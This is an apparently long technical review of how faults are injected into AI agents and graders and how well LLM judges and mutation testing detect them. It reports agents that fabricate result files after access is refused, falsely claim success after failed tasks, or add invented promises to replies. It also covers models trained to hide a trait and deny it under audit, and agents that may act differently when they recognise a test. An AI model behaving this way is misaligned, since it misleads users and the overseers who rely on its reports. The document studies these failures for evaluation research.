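For the Llama models, however, removing the failed call had a bad side effect. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after an error it couldn't fix. In both cases, the same note advised the model to tell the user what had happened.

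| How the model received the error | Stopped correctly |
|---|---|
| Error left in the tool result, no note | 95% |
| Failed call removed, note added to the user's earlier message | 2% |
| Failed call kept, note added as a new user message | 100% |

The smaller Llama 3.1 8B had the same problem, and stronger wording didn't solve it. With the added instruction "Do not call any tool again", it stopped in none of 60 cases. When the note came in a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60. An experimenter who tested only one placement of the note might conclude that these models are excellent at recognising a hopeless situation, or that they can't do it at all.

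Whether a model repeats a false result can also depend on where the result appears. Yang and colleagues found that six models repeated a false arithmetic result 40% of the time when it came from a tool, but only 2% of the time when the user supplied the same output. For search results, the source made almost no difference. The comparison is imperfect because the models had no tool to call when the user supplied the output.

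*Same Error, Different Recovery* also tests software that detects errors and automatically adds the note as a new user message. On ToolMaze's explicit faults, the software raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3 8B's pass rate on temporary faults rose from 3% to 43%. These gains came from changing the messages the model receives, so a ToolMaze score partly measures the harness.

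The same software made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. It offers no advice about a missing tool, which was the only fault that had clearly lowered recovery on those tasks. A better decision at one step may also not be enough to change the final state of a long task.

The note contains instructions for the model, so the improvement shows that models can follow well-placed advice, not that they can diagnose an error on their own. The best placement also varied between models, and Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse when the note came as a new message. The advice to retry is safe only for calls that can be repeated without harm.

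In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it. When the service refused access, the agent without the note reported the problem in 67% of runs with Qwen3 8B and 50% with Qwen3 32B. It wrote a result file anyway in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively, and must have made up the contents. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never made up a result.

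## Whether graders see the injected fault

A grader can't detect a fault that changes nothing in what it reads, so a tester needs to find out which faults a grader can detect before using it to score agents or mutants.

### Weak and strong mutation

Software testers have had names for this problem since the early 1980s. In *strong* mutation testing, a test kills a mutant only if the program's final output changes. In *weak* mutation testing, a test kills a mutant if the altered code computes a different value at some point during the test, even if the program returns the right answer.

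Mutant D shows the difference. It replaces `b < a` with `b <= a` in the function `smaller`. In the call `smaller(2, 2)`, the original comparison is false and the mutant's is true, so this test kills D in the weak sense. Both versions still return 2, and no test can kill D in the strong sense.

Weak mutation testing takes less computation, because a single run can often check many possible changes. But the error may never show in the output.

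For an agent, the counterpart of the output is whatever the grader reads. Suppose an agent refunds Mei Davis's water bottle without checking that the order is eligible. Its tool calls differ from a correct run's, but the final database and the message to Davis may be identical. A grader that reads the tool calls can detect the missing check, but even a very capable grader can't detect it from the message alone.

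### A support desk with known answers

In *trajectory-judge*, Hadi Mohammadi measured how much this matters when the grader is a language model. Mohammadi replaced the agent with a script that handles refund requests at a simulated support desk, in order to know exactly which runs were faulty without human labels. The script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies. The refund tool pays out even if the script hasn't checked eligibility, as a real payment system would.

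A program plants each fault by changing one step of the script and running the changed version, so all the tool results are genuine. The 400 runs consisted of 50 with each of six faults and 100 clean runs.

| Planted fault | End state | Reply to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Correct | Unchanged |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Correct | Unchanged |
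| Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | Wrong only if a restocking fee applies | Unchanged |
| Refunds the full price although the check authorised less | Wrong | Unchanged |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Wrong | Replaced by a holding message |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Correct | Changed |

Mohammadi calls a fault "loud" if it leaves the end state wrong and "silent" if it doesn't. These terms don't refer to error messages, so *outcome-breaking* is a clearer name for loud faults. A check of the final database would catch all the outcome-breaking faults and none of the silent ones. For the same reason, it can pass an airline agent that needlessly transfers customers to a human.

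### Subtracting the flags on clean runs

The first judge was Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model from 2024, which was given only the customer's request and the final reply. Its recall, the share of faulty runs it flagged, was between 34% and 76% on the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. The judge can't have detected the skipped checks or wrong refunds in the runs it flagged, because its input was the same for the faulty run as for the clean run.

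Mohammadi therefore reports *paired discrimination*, which is

flag rate on the faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from.

The judge flagged all 50 runs that stopped early, but it also flagged 17 of the 50 clean runs they were made from, so its paired discrimination on early stops was 1.00 − 0.34 = 0.66. When the script looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy, the judge flagged 17 of the 50 faulty runs and 17 of their 50 clean counterparts, so its paired discrimination was zero. It was also zero for the other three faults that left the reply unchanged.

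The recall figures differed because the faults occurred in different kinds of request. The judge objected to 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but to none of the 50 correct escalations for expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. Faults that can only occur where a refund is due therefore had the highest recall. When Mohammadi repeated the test with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four types fell to 20–26% and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

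Dividing the faults by severity doesn't solve the problem. The judge flagged 84% of outcome-breaking faults and 45% of the others, but it also flagged clean runs. Subtracting the clean-run rates leaves 39 and 5 percentage points. All of what remains comes from the early stops and the invented promises, the two faults that change the reply.

Recall can be even more misleading. Llama 3.1 8B, which read the full trajectories, had the highest recall of any judge in the study, 99%, because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. It did get some information from the trajectories, since it named the correct step in 222 of its 297 detections. The diagnosis tools in *SSCBench* over-flagged too, though less severely, blaming many agents for faults the agents had handled correctly.

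### Seeing the steps and being told to check them

Qwen2.5 14B did far better when it read the full trajectory with instructions to check each step against the written procedure. It flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs.

This judge's input and instructions both differed from the first judge's. Mohammadi later tested the two changes separately, with 141 clean runs.

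| Judge read | Judge was told to | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 32 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 22 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All steps | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0 |

The judge needed to see the steps to detect a fault that left the reply unchanged, but its instructions also affected what it caught. When it saw every step but was told to judge the reply, it caught all 100 refunds that were unchecked or too large, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 redundant lookups.

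No version was good at catching invented promises. In the original test, the step-checking judge flagged only 9 of 50. It caught all eight that used the same sentence, which promised a 10-euro voucher as an apology, but only one of the 42 that used one of the other three sentences. In one reply, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

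The judge had the information it needed to catch the invented promises. Its prompt included a procedure requiring the reply to assert only what the tool results supported, and it mentioned the reply in 39 of its 41 explanations for passing an invented promise. A majority vote over three judgements didn't help, because the judge mostly made the same mistake each time. A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool results might work better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

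A judge can also flag a fault without understanding it. The step-checking judge named the wrong type of fault in 74 of its 257 detections. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a stricter version of the measure to test whether judges notice outdated clauses. Both versions subtract false alarms on matched correct answers, but the stricter one counts a catch only if the judge gives the right reason.

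### Why 100 clean runs are too few

A developer might want to use the step-checking judge as a gate that automatically blocks every run it flags. No false alarms in 100 clean runs sounds good enough for that, but a judge with a true false alarm rate of 3.6% would still have about a 2.5% chance of passing 100 clean runs in a row. The upper end of the 95% interval is therefore

1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.036.

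The experiment can't distinguish a false alarm rate of 3.6% from a rate of zero. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 runs are faulty. The judge caught 86% of the planted faults, so it would block about 43 of the 50. If its false alarm rate were 3.6%, it would also block about 34 of the 950 correct runs, and only about 55% of the blocked runs would be faulty. If the rate were zero, all the blocked runs would be faulty.

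The judge that reads only the reply would be unusable as a gate, because it would block more than 300 correct runs to catch about 31 faulty ones.

Ruling out a false alarm rate above 0.5% would take about 740 clean runs with no alarms. At least about 90% of the blocked runs would then be faulty, if the judge still caught 86% of the faults. The clean runs would also have to resemble the agent's real work. Mohammadi's clean runs all follow one script, and a judge might be more likely to flag a correct run that takes an unusual route.

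### The same test with medical records

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) applied paired discrimination to agents that read patients' records and order tests and medication in a simulated hospital system. Six open-weight models judged 416 faulty trajectories, each made by planting one error in a correct run, such as a tenfold dose or another patient's number. The table gives the models' average results when they were told to check each step.

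| Judges read | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing the judge the system's responses helped as much as showing it the tool calls, and also removed most of the false alarms. Without the responses, a judge that sees an order for potassium has no way to check whether the patient's potassium was low. Adding the agent's own reasoning made grading slightly worse, and paired discrimination on misreported clinical values fell by 0.18.

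A judge could do well on this measure by reacting to any edit. To check for this, Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a request or adding a trailing zero to a number. These had little effect on the verdicts, so the judges were mostly responding to the errors.

Different graders missed different faults. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% of the planted errors but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check. A majority of the judges caught 95% of those 38, but only 35% of the misreported values, all of which the original grader caught. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a judge had called a run safe, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

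Combining the judges' majority vote with a rule-based checker raised detection to 97%. But Ghafouri had used the same checker to select the clean runs, so the checker couldn't raise a false alarm on any of them. The experiment therefore can't show how many correct runs the combination would reject.

### Graders that reject correct work

A grader that is too strict also makes planted faults harder to detect, because it leaves fewer passes for them to turn into failures.

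In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write grading programs for 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, valid and invalid. The score is the percentage of invalid solutions rejected minus the percentage of valid solutions rejected, so a grader that rejects everything scores zero. This resembles paired discrimination, except that the valid and invalid solutions are not matched in pairs.

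The best model in the main comparison, GPT-6-astra, scored 62. Its graders rejected 95% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67% of the valid ones. The other 18 models were also worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. In the records Yin and colleagues examined in detail, about nine in ten wrong rejections came from graders that rejected every solution to their task. For example, one grader for a credit-card task left a harmless lookup off its list of permitted tools. All nine valid solutions used that lookup, so the grader rejected them.

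Yin and colleagues also used mutation testing on the existing graders of the six benchmarks they took their tasks from. They altered one check in a grader and required the verdict to change for at least one of their test solutions. If no verdict changed, the test solutions gave no evidence that the check worked. This was one of six parts of an audit that led them to drop 45 of the original 267 tasks because of faulty graders. In 35 of those 45 tasks, the grader had counted skipped tests as passed.

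### Models altered to show a known trait

Some evaluations measure a tendency, such as flattery, instead of success on a task. These evaluations have no database to check, so researchers test them on *model organisms*, which are models they have altered to show a known trait.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, did this with a tool from the AI company Anthropic that generates an evaluation from a description of a trait. One language model invents scenarios and plays the user, and another scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the trait appears. Gupta and colleagues made each altered model by giving Claude hidden instructions to show one of ten traits. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated the comparison three times.

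The evaluation clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, because ordinary Claude already promoted itself about as often as the altered version did. In mutation testing, this would be an equivalent or nearly equivalent mutant, and missing it wouldn't count against the evaluation.

The design is close to mutation testing, with the altered models as the mutants. However, the researchers used the same description of the fault to alter the model and to generate the evaluation. The traits were also broad enough to appear in many conversations. The result of nine out of ten therefore shows that the tool can usually measure a trait that a researcher has already described, but it doesn't show how many unknown problems an evaluation would find.

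Graders can miss even a known trait if the conversation doesn't bring it out. One altered model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Its average score was about 6 points above the ordinary model's when most models played the user, but only 1 point above when GPT-5 did.

In a harder case, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*) trained five models to show a bad trait only in one specific context, each with a matched control that lacked the trait. Ten standard methods for provoking hidden behaviour produced the trait at indistinguishable rates in the altered models and the controls, which in mutation-testing terms means the tests never reached the fault.

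In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) removed the other advantage, knowing what to look for. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden traits and to deny it when asked. An auditing agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its trait. The guesses included the right trait in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the most helpful tool.

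These rates depended heavily on how the researchers planted the trait. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned the trait from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned the trait from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that traits planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own.

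The alteration can also damage the model, and an auditor might notice the damage instead of the trait. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the altered model's general abilities with the original's, which most earlier studies hadn't done. Mutating an agent's prompt carries the same risk, since a clumsy edit may do more than remove one rule.

### Planted faults and an agent's own mistakes

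A grader that misses a planted fault will probably miss a similar real one, so planted faults are useful for ruling out unreliable graders. Catching a planted fault is much weaker evidence that a grader is reliable.

Mohammadi compared planted faults with a model's own faults by having Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 refund requests. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which stopped early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them, although it flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The planted stops all ended with the message "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which plainly shows that the task is unfinished. The seven runs that the judge missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution.

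The judge that read only the reply flagged 11 of the 13 runs with real faults, more than the judge that saw every step, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker passed, compared with 4 for the other judge. Ten of the 13 faulty runs involved orders that the shop had already refunded, and in the original test the reply-only judge had objected to 10 of 16 correct runs of that kind. We can't tell how many of its 11 flags were real detections without a clean counterpart for each faulty run.

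The planted faults were also unrealistic in a way that disadvantaged the reply-only judge. When the script refunded too much, its reply still stated the authorised amount. The real agent stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies, so an overpayment would have been visible to the customer and the judge. None of its 60 replies was identical to the script's. Faults that leave the reply unchanged may therefore be rarer in practice than in the experiment.

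Rules can fit planted faults too closely as well. The checker had missed all 50 redundant lookups, so Mohammadi tried adding a rule that required the script's exact order of steps. The rule caught all of them and flagged no clean runs. When applied to the real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other rules, mostly because the agent had escalated a case more than once.

This comparison is small, and the same model was both agent and judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) has far more data on agents' own mistakes, from 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by eight model families. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent's last message claimed success. Five language models then judged a sample of these runs mixed with successful ones, using five prompts, including one with instructions to go through the conversation turn by turn.

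Advani measured how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would score 0.50, and the best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't improve the score. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success, whether or not the task was done. This is consistent with Mohammadi's judge missing invented promises and early stops.

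A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If a developer reviewed only the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false claims and the best judge would find 13%. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled runs, though. Its score also fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

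## Whether injected faults stand for real ones

Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops but only 6 of the 13 that a real agent made. Testing on the planted stops alone would have made the judge seem much better at catching early stops than it was. Mutation scores and fault-injection scores can mislead in the same way, because both are based on faults that an experimenter chose. Software engineers have compared such faults with real ones since the 1990s, but only some of their findings apply directly to agents.

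### Two hypotheses about faults

Mutation testing assumes that programmers' mistakes are small (the competent programmer hypothesis) and that tests that catch simple faults also catch complicated ones (the coupling effect).

Real faults often affect several lines of code, whereas a typical mutant changes one, so the two seldom look alike. Mutants can still stand for real faults as long as the same tests catch both. The argument for using mutants depends mostly on this assumption, known as the coupling effect.

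The first evidence for coupling came only from mutants. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) cites work by Offutt in which tests that caught single simple faults also caught combinations of them. Those combinations were still artificial. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) calls a complicated fault *coupled* to some simpler ones when any test that catches all the simpler faults also catches the complicated one. This definition fits any fault, so researchers can check for coupling in bugs that developers made and fixed.

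### Real faults in conventional programs

Andrews and colleagues compared mutants of Space, a C program of about 5,900 lines developed at the European Space Agency, with 38 real faults that its developers had corrected during testing and use. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each from a pool of 13,585 tests and ran them on the 38 faulty versions and on a tenth of the program's 11,379 mutants. The average suite detected 77% of the real faults and 75% of the mutants that at least one test in the pool could kill.

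They also used seven smaller programs in which people had planted faults by hand, trying to make them as realistic as possible. The suites detected 6 to 34 percentage points fewer of these faults than of the mutants. The collection's creators had thrown out every fault that 350 or more of their tests detected, about 38% of the total, which helps explain why the rest were hard to detect. An experimenter's sense of what is realistic can thus err in either direction, since hand-planted faults were harder to detect than real ones in this study, while Mohammadi's were easier.

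Only one of the eight programs, Space, had real faults, so the close match between 77% and 75% could be particular to that program. According to Just and colleagues, Namin and Kakarla later reused Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults.

Just and colleagues' own study is much larger. They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs for bug fixes, found 1,179 candidates, and kept the 357 they could reproduce and separate from unrelated changes. For each bug, they compared two versions of the developers' test suite that differed only in one new or strengthened test, which exposed the bug. If the version with that test killed more mutants, they counted the bug as coupled to at least one mutant.

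| Relation to mutants | Real bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled to at least one mutant | 262 | |
| Would need a stronger version of an existing operator | 25 | Searching for the first dot in a name instead of the last |
| Would need a new operator | 7 | Forgetting to escape special characters in a label |
| No suitable operator | 63 | Checking whether u × v is zero to find out whether u or v is zero |

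In the last example, the computer can round the product of two very small numbers to zero, so the check gives the wrong answer although neither number is zero. Most of the 63 bugs in that row were wrong algorithms, which the developers had to rewrite or extend.

Coupling held for 73% of the bugs, but it was often weak. When the extra test ran no new lines of code, it killed more mutants in only 59% of cases, and the average increase was two mutants. A developer could therefore write a test that catches a serious bug and see little change in the mutation score.

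Just and colleagues mutated the repaired programs, which probably makes mutation testing look better than it is. If a bug consisted of missing code, the repair added that code, and a mutant could then remove it. A tester who hasn't yet found the bug has no such code to mutate. The password-masking bug in Browser Use was of this kind, because the code had no case for a list inside another list. A mutant that deletes this case would resemble the original bug very closely, but it can only be made after a developer has added the case and fixed the bug.

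### The effect of suite size

Coupling is about individual bugs, but a mutation score works as a grade only if suites with higher scores also find more real bugs. Just and colleagues tested this with 35,141 automatically generated suites. For 182 of the 194 bugs they could use, the suites that detected the bug had significantly higher mutation scores than the suites that missed it, even when they counted only mutants in code that both suites ran.

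But they didn't control for the number of tests. A suite with more tests will usually kill more mutants and find more bugs, so the two can rise together even if mutants have little to do with real bugs. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs from four C programs. Most correlations between mutation score and bug detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75 among suites of varying size, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 among suites of equal size.

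Papadakis and colleagues suggest this is because the mutation score is an average over all mutants, and nearly all of them are irrelevant to any given bug. For half of the bugs, at least one mutant failed on nearly the same tests as the bug, with a similarity of 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, but such mutants made up less than 1% of the total.

Killing mutants can still be useful despite the weak correlation. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites improved bug detection by an average of 11% for the Java bugs and 46% for the C bugs. The difference wasn't significant for 93 of the 231 Java bugs and 9 of the 68 C bugs. Surviving mutants are therefore a good guide to which tests to write next, but a moderate difference in score between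 two suites is poor evidence that the higher-scoring one will catch more bugs.

Comparisons of agent test suites need the same control, which Kahani and Bagherzadeh's suites of different sizes lacked.

### Faults that would have reached users

Fault injection needs a different kind of realism. To learn how a live system copes with faults, an engineer should inject faults like those found in live systems, because developers have already removed many others through testing.

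Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues injected more than 40,000 software faults into a database system and ran its real test suite two million times (*Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, 2010). They concluded that 15% of the faults would not realistically have escaped testing. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems and proposes a classifier that automatically removes faults unlike those that remain in software after testing. It calls this filtering essential for meaningful results.

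The idea applies to some faults in agents. Smoke tests killed every killable mutant in which Kahani and Bagherzadeh had removed an allowed tool, so a developer who runs even a few quick checks would probably notice such a mistake before release. How well the agent copes with that mistake therefore matters less to customers. But the developer can't prevent an outage at an outside booking service by testing the agent. Evidence that injected outages are realistic has to come from records of past outages.

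A tester can't apply this filter when grading the same suite that was used for filtering. The filter removes every fault the suite catches, so the suite's mutation score on the remaining faults would be zero. For example, the developers' own tests would score zero on the historical harness bugs collected by Xiong and colleagues, because those tests had missed all of them.

### What carries over to agents

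The evidence from conventional programs transfers best to the harness, because it is ordinary code and its developers make ordinary mistakes. The share of harness bugs coupled to mutants may not be exactly the 73% found in Java programs, but there is no obvious reason to expect a very different figure. Researchers could measure it in the same way, using recorded bug fixes.

Faults injected into prompts and policies are harder to compare with real ones. Just and colleagues could start from 1,179 recorded bug fixes, but the studies that mutate agent configurations have no comparable collection of prompt edits known to have made an agent worse. When a tester deletes a sentence from a policy, nobody can look up how often developers do that by accident or what usually happens when they do.

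The competent programmer hypothesis is also less clear for prompts, because the size of an edit poorly predicts the size of its effect. In Yadav's airline experiment, cutting the policy to its first 40% lowered the pass rate on the generated scenarios by 0.02, while renaming one parameter of one tool lowered it by 0.10. The hypothesis also assumes that the original is close to correct, but deleting the 24-hour cancellation rule partly repaired an existing fault and improved the agent's results on the hand-written tasks that involve that rule.

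A planted prompt fault may still look convincing, as Rehan's mutated prompts are meant to. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies*, describe a similar trend in conventional software, where researchers use machine learning to plant faults that look like real ones. Yet a fault that looks real can be much easier or harder to detect than the faults it imitates, and coupling depends on whether the same tests fail for both.

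Of the real faults, a change of model is least like the small ones assumed in classical mutation testing. Bhardwaj opens *AgentAssay* with an imaginary support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has silently updated the model. Such an update can change how the agent reads every instruction, chooses every tool and words every reply, unlike a deleted sentence or a renamed parameter. One of Bhardwaj's mutation operators does replace the model, but that is a large change to the whole agent, so evidence about small faults doesn't show that it stands for real ones.

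When a developer plans to change models, the old and new models usually both exist, so the developer can run the suite on each and compare the results instead of simulating the change with an injected fault. Past upgrades known to have caused trouble would be better test cases for a suite than invented mutants.

### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

Bhardwaj's adequacy theorem is the most explicit attempt to connect mutants of an agent with real regressions. It states that a suite detects a real regression with a probability of at least

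τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)).

Here τ is again the suite's mutation score, δ is the size of the regression, and δ₀ is the average change in behaviour that a single mutation causes.

Bhardwaj's proof rests on two assumptions: any regression is equivalent to a chain of L mutations of the kinds on the operator list, and a suite can miss the regression only if it would miss every mutation in the chain. The suite kills a share τ of all mutants, so each mutation in the chain escapes with a probability of at most 1 − τ. If the escapes are independent, the whole chain escapes with a probability of at most (1 − τ)^L. Bhardwaj then takes L to be at least δ/δ₀, since a large change needs many average-sized mutations, and simplifies the result to the formula above.

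The last part of this argument is unnecessary. A chain contains at least one mutation, and the suite catches that one with probability at least τ, so under Bhardwaj's assumptions the suite detects a regression of any size with probability at least τ. The formula multiplies τ by a number below 1, so its bound is always lower than the one the assumptions already imply. With a perfect mutation score, for example, the assumptions make detection certain, but the formula gives a bound of only 63% for a regression of size δ₀.

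The guarantee thus comes entirely from three assumptions: real regressions are made of mutations, catching one of these mutations means catching the regression, and the suite catches these mutations as often as it catches mutants in general. Independence, δ and δ₀ add nothing to it. The first two assumptions are the coupling effect, and the third is that the mutants are a representative sample. Someone who doubts that mutation scores predict the detection of real regressions would doubt exactly these assumptions.

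One good reason to doubt that injected faults stand for real ones in agents is that changes can cancel out. Without the 24-hour rule, Yadav's airline agent passed four more of the hand-written tasks that involve the rule. If a release removed the rule and also broke a tool that four other tasks needed, the average pass rate would stay the same. A test suite that would catch the broken tool alone could miss the two changes together.

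A suite also catches some kinds of mutation more often than others. Under the K-Outcome criterion, Kahani and Bagherzadeh's task-style tests killed 56% of killable mutants overall, but 100% of those with a removed agent and 26% of those whose tools returned errors or garbled data. If most real regressions at a company involve broken tools, 26% is a better forecast than 56% of the share such tests would catch.

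The number of mutations also doesn't follow from the size of the effect. Changing the model is one mutation on Bhardwaj's list of operators, but it could have five times the average effect. δ/δ₀ would then be 5, and the proof would count that one mutation as at least five separate chances of detection.

Bhardwaj gives no value for δ₀ and acknowledges that nobody has validated the coupling assumption at scale for agents. Bhardwaj describes the paper's experiments as initial evidence, but they included no known regression that a test suite could have caught or missed.

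Yadav's results suggest that δ₀ would be hard to measure. If the size of a change is the drop in pass rate it causes, the seven airline defects had an average size of about 0.02 on the hand-written tasks and 0.05 on the generated scenarios, which differ by a factor of almost three. This difference may be due to chance, because the intervals around the individual drops on the hand-written tasks extended about 0.15 on either side.

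### Comparing planted faults with real failures

Without a record of causes, researchers can start from agents' known failures. Yadav modelled the seven defects on failure types from MAST, a catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, and from studies of bug reports and developers' questions about agents. This makes the defects less likely to be unlike anything that occurs in practice, but each may still be atypical of its type, and Yadav warns that no result extends beyond the single example tested. Testing two or three examples of each type, with repeated runs, would be a first check on whether the results hold more widely.

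Catalogues of failures are also hard to turn into injected faults, because they mainly record what an agent did wrong, whereas an experimenter has to inject a cause. The experimenter can delete an instruction or falsify a tool result, but the agent may not then fail in the recorded way. The table compares some failures that occurred without fault injection to the most similar experiments.

| Failure in ordinary runs | Closest planted or injected fault | Main difference |
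|---|---|---|
| The agent claims success although the task failed (616 of 1,730 failed runs in Advani's data) | *SSCBench* blocks an update and returns a success message | In the ordinary runs, nobody had altered the tool's reply |
| The agent has evidence of an error but never mentions it (41 of the 95 failed runs studied by Wang, Wen and colleagues) | *SSCBench* returns a false result and leaves the true record available | The false information comes from a tool, and the experimenter guarantees a way to discover it |
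| The agent stops early (13 of 60 runs in Mohammadi's small test) | Mohammadi's script stops and sends a holding message | Several real stops came with a reply that sounded like a resolution |

The ordinary failures in all three rows of the table can happen even when every tool works. Most faults that researchers inject into agents are failures of something around the model, such as a timeout, a truncated result or a misdirected message. Lists of injected faults seldom include the first failure in the table, a confident claim of success after a failed task. The model itself produces this failure, so researchers can provoke it, or write it into a transcript to test a grader, but they can't switch it on in a live agent the way they can switch off a tool.

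Some realistic tool failures are rare in experiments too. Xu injected lost confirmations, which can make a retry harmful, but ToolMaze and *ReliabilityBench* do not include them.

How common each fault is matters as much as whether it is on the list. ToolMaze's agents recovered from 81.4% of temporary explicit faults, but from an average of only about 28% of the other three kinds. If all four kinds are equally common, the average recovery rate is 41%. If instead 90% of a company's tool failures are temporary and come with an error message, and the other three kinds share the remaining 10% equally, the same agents would recover from 76% of faults. Only a record of the company's actual failures could show which rate its customers will experience.

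An injected fault may also be unrepresentative because the agent recognises it as a test and takes more care than usual. Few real services would send ToolMaze's message "Tool Permanently Removed", for example. Zhu and colleagues, Kaynar and colleagues and Gupta measured how agents responded to injected faults, but not whether the agents took them for tests. An experimenter could look for this effect by giving agents synthetic errors in some runs and errors of the same kind copied from a real service's logs in others. A difference in recovery wouldn't prove that the agents had recognised a test, since the wording alone could matter, but it would show that the synthetic errors were a poor substitute for real ones.

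### A study that could decide the matter

To validate mutation testing for agents, researchers would need to test whether suites that score higher on mutants also detect more real regressions. The method of Just and colleagues would work for this with a few changes. Researchers would search the histories of agent projects for regressions that developers traced to a prompt, a tool definition, a permission or a new model, and rebuild the agent as it was before and after each one. They would have to run both versions repeatedly to confirm that the agent became worse.

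Just and colleagues kept 30% of their candidates, and at that rate 100 usable regressions would require about 330 candidates. The share kept would probably be lower for agents, because a regression may depend on a model version that the provider no longer offers. One hundred regressions would be enough for a useful answer. If a suite detected half of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate would extend about 10 percentage points either way.

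The researchers would then assemble many suites with the same number of tests and the same number of runs. They would choose the mutation operators before looking at the regressions, score every suite on the mutants, and correct the scores for false kills, measured on unchanged copies of the agent. If the suites with higher corrected scores also caught more of the recorded regressions, there would be some reason to trust mutation scores for grading suites. If the relationship disappeared among suites of equal size, developers could get the same information by counting tests.

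To test whether agents that recover from injected faults also recover from real ones, researchers could collect the errors and bad data that tools returned during real incidents, replay them to a range of agents, and compare the results with the agents' scores on injected faults. If those scores predict recovery from the replayed faults no better than the agents' success rates in runs without faults do, the injected faults have added nothing to an ordinary benchmark.

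This comparison needs many agents. A correlation of 0.6 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level with 24 models, as in *AgentNoiseBench*, but not with nine, as in *ToolMaze*.

Replaying incidents is also difficult in practice because the log contains only the replies to calls that the original agent made. A better agent might query a tool that the original never tried, and the log would contain no reply. The researchers would therefore need to rebuild the affected service in a test environment, with its data as they were at the time of the incident, and let each agent choose its own calls as it deals with the failure.
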